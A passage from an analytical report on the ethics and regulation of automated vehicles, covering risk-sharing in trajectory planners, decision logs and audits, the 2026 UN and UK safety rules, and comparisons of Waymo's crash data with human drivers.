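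Suppose a designer is 80 percent confident that the planner should minimise total risk, and 20 percent confident that it should minimise the highest risk to any one person. With the original estimates, the wide pass scores 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 20 = 45.6, and the close pass scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 42 = 48.4. Lower scores are better, so the designer should choose the wide pass, even though the close pass is slightly better under the more probable theory.

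The main objection is that different theories may share no common scale. With these three people, minimising total risk and minimising average risk always lead to the same choice, but switching from totals to averages divides the numbers by three and gives this theory less influence. If the designer is only 5 percent confident in minimising the highest individual risk, the close pass wins with the lower score, 49.6 to 50.4, when the other theory uses totals. When it uses averages, the wide pass wins, 17.5 to 17.9, even though the road and the designer's moral beliefs are the same.

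Absolute prohibitions make the problem worse by creating a moral version of the freezing robot problem. If a theory treats killing as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability that the theory is correct outweighs everything else, and the vehicle can't drive at all.

If designers rescale each theory's scores so that its best option gets 0 and its worst gets 1, the result depends on which options they include. With only the two passes, the wide pass is preferred when designers have more than 50 percent confidence in the theory that says to minimise the highest individual risk. Adding waiting as a third option lowers that threshold to about 7 percent, even if nobody would choose to wait because it takes too long.

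A common scale is unnecessary when every plausible theory favours the same option. Waiting behind the cyclist has the lowest total risk and the lowest risk to any one person. But theories can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable to save a few seconds, and the planner needs a value for this trade-off before it can overtake.

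## Explaining and checking the vehicle's choices

When an automated car overtakes the cyclist, its planner accepts some added risk to her to save the passenger time. Different people may have different questions about that choice. The passenger may wonder why the car sat behind a bicycle for half a minute and then pulled out. If the car hits the cyclist, she will want to know whether a different setting would have given her more room. A crash investigator needs to know what the sensors detected and what the software predicted. A regulator cares less about a single pass than about the policy that governs thousands of them, and the public may want to know who chose that policy.

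*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) contains non-binding recommendations from an independent group of 14 experts advising the European Commission. The group wants manufacturers to give people "factual, intelligible explanations" of automated decisions, particularly after something has gone wrong, in terms that suit the listener's expertise. It separates this duty from blame and liability, so a company might have to explain a crash that was nobody's fault.

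An explanation of the vehicle's behavior must refer to the choices of at least one person who designed, controlled or used the system, though it need not trace each movement to one person's action. "The camera missed her" would therefore be incomplete without an account of who decided that the camera was good enough.

### A log of the options

A planner with an explicit cost function can supply much of this information, because the software has already calculated the figures and only has to save them. Suppose the planner in the cyclist example gives average risk and inequality a weight of 1 each, and waiting has a delay cost of 30. With all figures per 100,000, its log might look like this:

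| | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Inequality | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass wide | 20 | 20 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Pass close | 4 | 4 | 42 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 0 | 42.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 30 | 33.0 |

The car passes wide because that has the lowest total. Anyone with the log can also work out what would have changed the choice, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The European expert group recommends such explanations as a safe and easy way to investigate why a vehicle stopped or swerved. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

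| Change | New choice |
|---|---|
| Inequality weight below 0.03 | Pass close |
| Inequality weight above 4.1 | Wait |
| Delay cost below 19.7 | Wait |
| Probability of hitting the cyclist in the wide pass above 0.00055, instead of 0.0002 | Wait |

The passenger's question is mostly about the delay cost. The cyclist can see that the car would have passed close to them only if its designers had cared almost nothing about sharing the risk. An investigator would probably start with the last row, because it concerns a fact about the road, not a value judgement.

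The log also has to record which check removed each option. If the planner had a maximum acceptable risk of 30, it would reject the close pass regardless of the weights.

Auditors can use the same method to look for faults in the formula. An auditor who raised only the cyclist's risk in the wide pass would see the total cost fall, and could discover the levelling-down problem this way without knowing the philosophical literature. Geisslinger and colleagues published tools for analysing and visualising their planner's behaviour, so outsiders can run such tests.

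Storage is not a serious obstacle to logging the planner's risk estimates. A planner that compares 50 trajectories ten times a second, with six road users in each scene, produces about 11 million risk figures an hour. At four bytes each, these take up 43 megabytes, far less than the camera images do. Manufacturers may worry more that the log would reveal their methods to competitors or help someone sue.

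### What a log leaves out

Suppose the car passes wide and hits the cyclist, and the log shows an estimated probability of 0.0002 for that collision. She may have been very unlucky, or the estimate may have been far too low, and one log isn't enough to tell which. Over 5,000 similar passes, we would expect about one collision if the estimates were accurate and about ten if they were ten times too low. Checking the probabilities therefore requires pooled records from many vehicles. Even then, someone has to decide which passes count as similar. If the estimates are right for adults but too low for children on bicycles, pooling the two groups could hide the error.

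A log also contains only the people whom the vehicle detected. Hölzer traces unequal treatment to sensors, data and algorithms. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. An overall test score can also hide poor results for groups that are rare in the training data, unless developers break it down by, for example, height or skin tone. A planner that gives everyone's risk equal weight could therefore protect children less well without any fault appearing in its log, because the log omits any child whom the software missed. To find such effects, the expert group recommends investing in auditing tools and field experiments designed for automated vehicles.

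The log also can't justify the weights, because it records the figure of 30 for delay but not the reason for choosing 30 over 15. Nolte and colleagues want regulations to encourage developers to document their reasons whenever they trade off different people's needs and values. This documentation could include who chose the figure, what evidence they used and which alternatives they rejected. The reasons might still be bad, but critics could then dispute specific claims.

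### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

An end-to-end driving system is much harder to explain. It uses one or more neural networks, trained together, to turn sensor readings into a trajectory. Developers often train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting millions of parameters until its output resembles what the drivers did. If those drivers left cyclists about a metre of room, the system will tend to do the same. It may have no explicit weights for competing considerations and no list of rejected options to save.

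Companies also use this approach. In 2024, Tesla replaced most of its driver-assistance software's hand-written code for city streets with an end-to-end network, and the British company Wayve has built its driving software around end-to-end learning.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* objects on democratic grounds to vehicles copying human drivers. If most people speed on a certain road, a vehicle that learns from them will speed there too, and its designers will in effect have legalised something that elected legislators prohibited. Developers could remove the speeding from the training data, but they would then be deciding which human habits are acceptable, and many habits, such as how closely drivers follow a small car, are not clearly legal or illegal.

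Auditors can still test such a system from the outside by changing one detail of a scene and running it again. Suppose a network passes the cyclist close. In a second version of the scene, the oncoming car is further away, which halves the chance of hitting it on either pass, and the network now passes wide. Let *k* again be the weight of the passenger's risk, with everyone else's at 1, and ignore inequality. If the network were minimising total weighted risk, its choices would imply the following:

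| | Total for passing wide | Total for passing close | Network's choice | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 20*k* + 32 | 4*k* + 46 | Close | *k* above 0.875 |
| Oncoming car further away | 10*k* + 22 | 2*k* + 44 | Wide | *k* below 2.75 |

The network behaves as if *k* were between 0.875 and 2.75, and testing more scenes would narrow the range. But these totals use the auditor's estimates of the risks, which may differ from what the network has learned. If the network's behaviour reflected half the danger to the cyclist that the auditor estimated on both passes, the same two choices would imply a *k* below 0.875. An auditor can't tell from these choices alone whether the network favours its passenger or underestimates the danger to the cyclist, a difference that might reasonably matter to the victim of a crash.

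Other methods highlight the parts of a camera image that most affected the output, or generate an explanation in words. Highlighting a cyclist suggests that she influenced the vehicle's path, but it doesn't show how much the network would increase her risk to save a second. A generated explanation such as "I slowed down for the cyclist" may sound plausible but not match the calculation that made the vehicle brake.

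Developers can also combine the two kinds of planner, using a network to propose trajectories and an explicit formula to choose one. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021) proposes ethical goal functions as part of such hybrid systems. The combination restores the log of options, risks and weights, but only for the trajectories that the network proposes. If the network never proposes the wide pass, the formula can't choose it, and a reader of the log would not learn that it was possible.

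### The Ethical Decision Head

Some researchers have tried to teach ethics directly to a network. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that would take over when braking can't prevent a collision and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The researchers compiled 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. The network's input for each scenario is 40 numbers, including the vehicle's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. A written codebook gives the correct answer under each of two theories. The "utilitarian" answer is the option that hits the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer is always to stay on course.

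Most of the training signal came from human preferences. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, looked at pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each trajectory a score *r* that predicted their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 percent. The decision network then learned by trial and error to choose actions that earned a high reward. That reward gave a weight of 0.7 to the reward model's score and 0.3 to a set of fixed safety rules.

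After two million training steps, the network gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the network directly on the fixed reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. This can't be a simple share of the 40 test scenarios, since 36 correct answers would be 90 percent and 37 would be 92.5. It may be a figure from training, so the gap between the two training methods on unfamiliar scenarios could be smaller.

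Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked redirecting harm, even when doing so would have saved lives, and that the network accurately learned these preferences. The evidence for this is weak. With feedback, the network never swerved left in 200 scenarios, although left was correct in 100 of them. A dislike of redirecting harm would not explain why it swerved right but never left. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings, which seems a more likely cause. They caution that their finding concerns two particular raters.

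The labels don't match either moral theory. Only pedestrians count in the codebook, rather than everyone, as utilitarianism requires, so a swerve that killed four passengers to save one pedestrian would be acceptable under the codebook.

The Kantian label is further from its source. Kant prohibited using people merely as a means. A driver who swerves into an empty lane uses nobody, yet the codebook requires the vehicle to stay on course, whoever is in front of it. An optional penalty in the same paper is closer to Kant because it applies only to swerves that injure someone, but the researchers left it off by default. They acknowledge that a network could get every Kantian answer right by ignoring the scenario, and they treat the Kantian half of the experiment only as a check that the training worked.

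The study illustrates how researchers might audit a learned planner. They noticed the missing left swerves because they could compare the network with a codebook. Hölzer points out that software that keeps learning from traffic would need long testing against a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet produced.

### Rules that software can follow

That definition could come from the law. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) argue that it currently doesn't. They constructed three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and analysed what EU and German rules would require an automated vehicle to do. They found the rules incomplete and very vague. The rules are written for human readers and don't account for the fact that a vehicle perceives its surroundings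 imprecisely and can only predict probabilities.

If regulators don't turn words such as "reasonable" into numbers, manufacturers must. Sütfeld and colleagues object to private companies making ethical decisions that affect public safety. They conclude that translating these words into numbers is so ambiguous that the present rules don't meaningfully guide or limit the vehicles.

A rule that sets a minimum distance also needs to set the probability with which a vehicle must keep it. Suppose a rule requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and the software's estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A car that plans for exactly 1.5 metres will break the rule about half the time. To comply 99 percent of the time, it has to plan for 2.2 metres, which may be impossible on a narrow road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act comes closer to setting a required probability.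 According to Nolte and colleagues, it counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, though someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Others have reached similar conclusions from the engineering side. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2023) find existing traffic rules too inconsistent and ambiguous for machines to interpret. Nolte and colleagues criticise contradictory wording in German law because it leaves developers unsure what they must do. Vagueness therefore causes problems even for the companies that seem to benefit from the freedom it gives them.

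One objection is that companies can game precise rules. Suppose the law limits the cyclist's risk to 10 per 100,000. The wide pass fails at 12. But if the manufacturer adopted a new prediction model that put the probability of hitting her at 0.00015 instead of 0.0002, her calculated risk would fall to 9 and the pass would be legal, with no change on the road. Volkswagen gamed precise rules more crudely by programming diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them.

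Precise rules may also become outdated. According to the Scottish Law Commission, many respondents to a UK consultation on automated vehicles stressed that regulators must be able to revise the rules as the technology develops. Values change too, which is one reason Autili and colleagues want systems to keep updating their record of people's ethical preferences.

*Ethics of automated vehicles* considers speeding and driving onto the pavement, which can sometimes make a situation safer. It argues that current traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles, but that writing special rules for them would be inappropriate. It instead proposes goal functions, which specify what the vehicle should achieve. These avoid the need to list every permitted exception, but their weights have to be as precise as any rule.

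These objections are better reasons for revising and checking the rules than for keeping them vague. Regulators could compare a manufacturer's risk estimates with its fleet's actual collisions, and keep some test scenarios secret. Detailed rules can also change fairly quickly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, already has an amended version dated March 2026. If a rule sets a numerical limit, regulators can also simulate the effects of a new value before they adopt it. Under a vague rule, a manufacturer can make the same questionable choices, and regulators have more difficulty proving that the manufacturer broke the law.

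### What vehicles must record

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules require each vehicle to have a system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

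Under UN recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this recorder logs the time of certain events, such as someone switching the automated system on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for, or the vehicle resorting to a fallback manoeuvre. It also stores continuous motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. A correction to the draft rules from April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the transport research company TRL, adds that vehicles must keep the data for a set period, protect it from tampering and let authorised people retrieve it in a standard format.

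A record of the seven seconds before a crash would cover about 70 planning cycles of a planner like the Munich group's. But the summary of the recommendations does not include rejected trajectories, risk estimates or weights. From the listed data alone, an investigator could establish that the car passed 80 centimetres from the cyclist, but not whether the planner had considered and rejected a wider pass.

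Replaying the recorded data through the same software could fill some of this gap. If the vehicle used an explicit planner, the replay would reproduce the missing log. If it used an end-to-end network, the investigator could change details of the scene and see how the trajectory changes. This works only if the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the software and the recorder has stored all of the software's inputs. Camera images alone would not be enough for a planner that also used lidar.

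A recorder that stores detailed data only around a trigger also misses the ethical choices made in ordinary driving. A vehicle may shift slightly towards small cars and away from trucks a million times without triggering the recorder. When a crash does happen, 14 seconds of data from one vehicle won't reveal the pattern. Finding the pattern would require lane positions from a whole fleet's uneventful journeys, and collecting those means observing many people who never agreed to it. The expert group wants companies to tell pedestrians and other road users when vehicles are gathering data about them, but someone crossing the street is harder to inform than a passenger with an app.

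## Deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough for the road

Approving an automated vehicle means judging a fleet over years of driving, not one manoeuvre. A planner may estimate that a wide pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 12 per 100,000. A regulator also needs to know how often such passes happen, how often they go wrong in ways the planner did not predict, and how many people human drivers would have injured on the same roads.

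### The risk management cycle

Manufacturers manage these risks in a cycle. They identify hazards, estimate the risk of each, set a limit, reduce any risk above it, and monitor the vehicles on the road. For example, a manufacturer might worry that the car will detect cyclists too late when they come out of side streets. If the risk estimated from crash records and simulations is above the limit, the manufacturer could make the car slow down near such junctions, then check the estimate against near misses recorded after launch.

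Near misses matter because injuries are too rare to give early warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

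Several standards describe parts of this cycle. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent it. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be. ISO 26262 does not state how much risk is acceptable or how much each safety measure reduces it. This worked for ordinary cars because engineers knew from experience which measures were enough and a human driver could usually step in.

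ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed but not well enough, for example when a camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. It requires manufacturers to set their own limit for acceptable risk. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It also calls for a log of every known hazard and what the developer has done about it.

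ISO 39003, a guidance standard from 2023, lists ethical matters to consider when designing how a vehicle makes decisions, but does not prescribe what the vehicle should decide. Two manufacturers could follow it and still divide risk between passengers and cyclists quite differently.

### The risk management core

Markus Maurer's group at the Technical University of Braunschweig wants manufacturers to write down the numbers that ISO 26262 leaves out. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) propose that developers estimate the risk, compare it with an explicit limit, specify measures to close the gap, and repeat these steps until the remaining risk is below the limit. The safety case then gives the reasons for believing the result.

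For each safety measure, developers record two things separately: how much it would reduce the risk if it always worked, and how reliably it works. An emergency brake that could prevent 90 percent of a certain kind of collision but works 95 percent of the time prevents 85.5 percent. It can also create a new risk by braking for no reason in front of a truck.

Salem and colleagues apply the loop to the vehicle's specified behaviour. If *T* is the behaviour that the specification calls for and *H* is all behaviour that can cause harm, the requirement is

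risk of (*T* ∩ *H*) + risk of (*H* \ *T*) < acceptable risk

The first term covers harm from a vehicle that does what its designers intended, and the second covers harm from one that departs from the specification, for example by braking too late.

Salem and colleagues give the example of a van that stops at a zebra crossing if a pedestrian is near it. Someone who crosses the road a little before the zebra crossing does not meet that condition, so the van keeps going, as specified. They imagine 1,000 such vans in Berlin, each running 22 hours a day and having three near misses with pedestrians a year, and assume that one in 3,000 of these near misses is fatal. This gives one death in about 8 million hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

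The developers base the limit on human drivers in Berlin, who killed one pedestrian at a zebra crossing in six years. At about 359 million hours of driving a year, that is 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. (The paper gives the yearly distance as 8.6 million kilometres, but the result requires 8.6 billion.) The vans would be about 270 times as dangerous, so the developers have to change the specification to require the van to infer from the surrounding traffic whether someone is about to cross.

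The figures for the vans are assumptions, but the example shows a difficulty with explicit limits. The human rate comes from a single death, so the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower or five times higher. If the vans exactly met the limit, the whole fleet would kill a pedestrian at a zebra crossing about once every 270 years. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by counting deaths, so the safety case would have to rely on simulations, near misses and the quality of the developer's reasoning.

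The comparison also covers only one hazard. A van that was worse than human drivers at zebra crossings might still kill fewer people overall. Salem and colleagues leave open how society should weigh such trade-offs.

### Tests of acceptable risk

Car safety standards usually define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. This definition allows some risk to remain, but someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

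British health and safety law requires companies to make many risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose better radar for a fleet would cost £3 million and prevent ten serious injuries, each valued at £250,000. The radar would fail a simple cost-benefit comparison because its benefit is only £2.5 million, but this test would probably require it, even if the fleet was already much safer than human drivers. However, a dangerous vehicle could pass the test if its faults were expensive enough to fix, so regulators often add an upper limit on the risk allowed.

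A vehicle has a *positive risk balance* if it is safer than human drivers. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), this usually means that it has a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles. The paper recommends also considering injuries, the conditions in which the vehicle drives, and whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

The remaining, more demanding test compares the vehicle with a *careful and competent driver*. Suppose sober, attentive people do 90 percent of all driving and cause 2 injuries per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted people do the rest and cause 10. The average is 2.8. An automated vehicle that causes 2.5 injuries per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

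Regulators can also define careful driving by how a vehicle behaves instead of by its injury rate, and assess it as a driving examiner would. This is practical because it does not require millions of miles of data. But an examiner can infer less from one good drive by software than from one by a person. People who drive well in town can usually also recognise an overturned truck, while software may drive smoothly for a year and then fail to recognise one.

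### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted its framework for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

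The framework combines two of the tests. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a "general concept" that works for any technology. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply the concept. They may compare their system with a model of a human driver, a list of good driving behaviours, or both, and the guidance does not favour any method.

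According to session notes in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits rules that must cover both motorway trucks and city taxis, and everything in between. However, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with quite different ideas of a careful driver, so the outcome depends heavily on how critically the authorities read each safety case.

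The discussions of unavoidable collisions mostly concern fault. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing every collision as an example of failing the requirements, because the system does not cause some collisions and cannot avoid others, for example when someone suddenly appears in its path. Another proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, asks manufacturers to analyse the cause of any collision during testing and, if their system contributed, to show what they have fixed. Neither proposal addresses whom a vehicle should put at risk when it cannot protect everyone.

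The experts also discussed who counts as a road user. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the expert group postponed the question.

A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which was put to a vote in June. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take about a month to come into force. Under the Global Technical Regulation, each country is expected to start adopting the rules into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

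Countries are also developing their own rules. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The United States is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment.

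### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without them. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary would use the final version when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle and when reporting each year on the whole fleet.

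*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, a standard British law already uses to judge people's driving. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had also considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or just safer than the average driver. The government argues that its standard is stricter than the average driver's, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that it matches the UN rules. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had offered a measurable definition of one, and because extra requirements could delay vehicles that would save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

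Ten principles describe how such a vehicle should behave. It should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. anticipate hazards
4. adapt to the road and weather
5. be predictable
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with everyone, especially those most at risk
8. respond properly to the emergency services
9. stay within the limits of its design
10. suit the place where it drives

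The tenth principle also covers comparisons with human drivers. These should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Fleets in Britain are still too small to produce enough data, local crash records are unreliable, and the results would come only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to require vehicles to meet a numerical target before launch, but they will be weaker once thousands of vehicles are on the road.

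The draft leaves out explainability and protection against hacking, which the government wants to handle in other rules. It also leaves out the ability to drive without human supervision, which the government considers implicit, as well as passengers' wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with investigators. Leaving explainability to other rules is risky, because without it the authorities may be unable to tell whether a vehicle followed the other principles or was lucky.

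The draft's closest approach to a rule on sharing risk is its sixth principle, which says vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and others while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Elsewhere, *Automated vehicles* states more strictly that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, much like the European recommendation that no category of road user be made worse off. A fleet that halved most injuries but raised those of cyclists by 5 percent would fail the stricter version but might satisfy the sixth principle.

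Under the principle, a vehicle should also minimise potential harm when risks occur, but the principle does not define whose harm counts or how to combine harms. Those choices can determine how much room a car gives a cyclist when passing.

### What fleet crash data show

The best data on driverless vehicles come from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of 58). The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

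| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The crash counts for vulnerable road users are small, but luck is unlikely to explain them. Nine crashes with cyclists are compatible with a long-run average of 4 to 17 over this distance, still far below 65.

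Waymo's researchers estimated the human figures from police reports in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate because, according to a national estimate, police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82, and the reduction for cyclists about 80 percent instead of 86.

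The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerved to avoid the Waymo car and another car hit her, the crash would not appear, though the human figures have the same gap. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, because at the national rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, only three or four would be expected from human drivers over this distance.

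The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures compare Waymo's cars with the average driver, which is the test for a positive risk balance. They don't directly show that the cars match a careful and competent driver, as the British and UN rules require. Waymo's researchers say they cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those people drive. Still, careful drivers would have to be about 20 times safer than average to match a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes.

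In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, which has the smallest reduction in one and the largest in the other. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that IIHS found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes in the same cities are 71, 65 and 90 percent. The comparisons evidently count different crashes, since the rate that IIHS gives for Waymo's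 cars is almost twice Waymo's own injury rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is also more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Both comparisons favour Waymo overall, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which crashes and which human drivers researchers choose.

*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) criticises the data behind the IIHS study because information about automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than records of human crashes. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result. These figures concern only one company, and another manufacturer's vehicles could be much less safe.

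### How a lower total can hide a higher risk

In Waymo's data, injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This may not be true of every fleet. Suppose another company's software is very good at avoiding cars but often misjudges where cyclists are going. The table gives invented numbers of injuries per 100 million miles.

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
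|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 300 | 150 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Cyclists | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Total | 390 | 250 | −36% |

This fleet has a positive risk balance despite the added danger to cyclists. Philip Koopman and William Widen call such a shift "risk transfer". In work summarised in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they give it as one of several reasons why being safer than human drivers overall is not enough.

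The benefit would also become visible before the harm. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have injured about 25 people instead of 39, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. It would have injured 6 cyclists instead of 4, and an increase that large would happen by chance about 21 percent of the time. A regulator who waited for statistically convincing evidence of both the benefit and the harm would approve the fleet long before noticing the danger to cyclists. Regulators therefore need to investigate early signs of danger, such as near misses with cyclists, in addition to examining separate figures for each group.

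### Whether to deploy as soon as the total falls

The argument for early deployment is that every delay leads to more deaths, as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin contends in his essay *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). About 115 people die on American roads each day on average, with little publicity. Slotkin blames a double standard, in which people compare automated vehicles with an idealised version of themselves because nearly every driver believes they are better than average.

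Even a modest improvement could save many people. If automated vehicles did a tenth of all driving and were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 2.3 of those 115 deaths a day, or 840 a year. Waiting two years for a better version would result in about 1,700 more deaths. Developers also learn from driving on real roads, so waiting might delay the better version.

This argument assumes that the total will fall, which is hard to know beforehand. Based on Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes, a new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer than human drivers. For deaths, the distance is about 230 million miles. A major software update could make some of that evidence out of date. The manufacturer can gather the evidence only by putting vehicles on the road, which is a reason to start with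 a small fleet and expand it as the evidence accumulates.

Koopman and Widen are also concerned about negligence, which a good average safety record does not excuse. Suppose a company knows that its cars often fail to recognise people in wheelchairs, and could fix the fault cheaply. The lives its cars save elsewhere would not justify leaving the fault unfixed, just as the lives a surgeon saves do not justify driving drunk.

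A fleet can also fail in ways that individual drivers do not, because one cause can stop many vehicles at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights because they sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could respond. Slotkin uses the case to illustrate the double standard, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. But crash statistics would not include an ambulance stuck behind the stopped cars.

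Others think the comparison with human drivers sets too low a standard. Ren Zaro Fitzgerald, in an article listed in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives*, writes that being safer than humans is better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". This is a good reason to keep demanding improvements after approval, but a weaker reason to keep a safer vehicle off the road, unless the vehicle replaces an even safer option, such as a bus or a lower speed limit.

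The case for early deployment is strongest for a fleet with results like Waymo's, where the reduction is large and every group of vulnerable road users seems to benefit. It is much weaker for the invented fleet that injures more cyclists. Regulators could still allow that fleet only on motorways at first, where there are no cyclists, and require the company to fix its predictions before the cars enter a city.

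## What regulators forbid in trading one life against another

A fleet can pass an approval test based on total injuries while protecting some people at the expense of others. German law has restricted such trades since 2021, based on principles that the country's Federal Constitutional Court applied to hijacked aircraft in 2006.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

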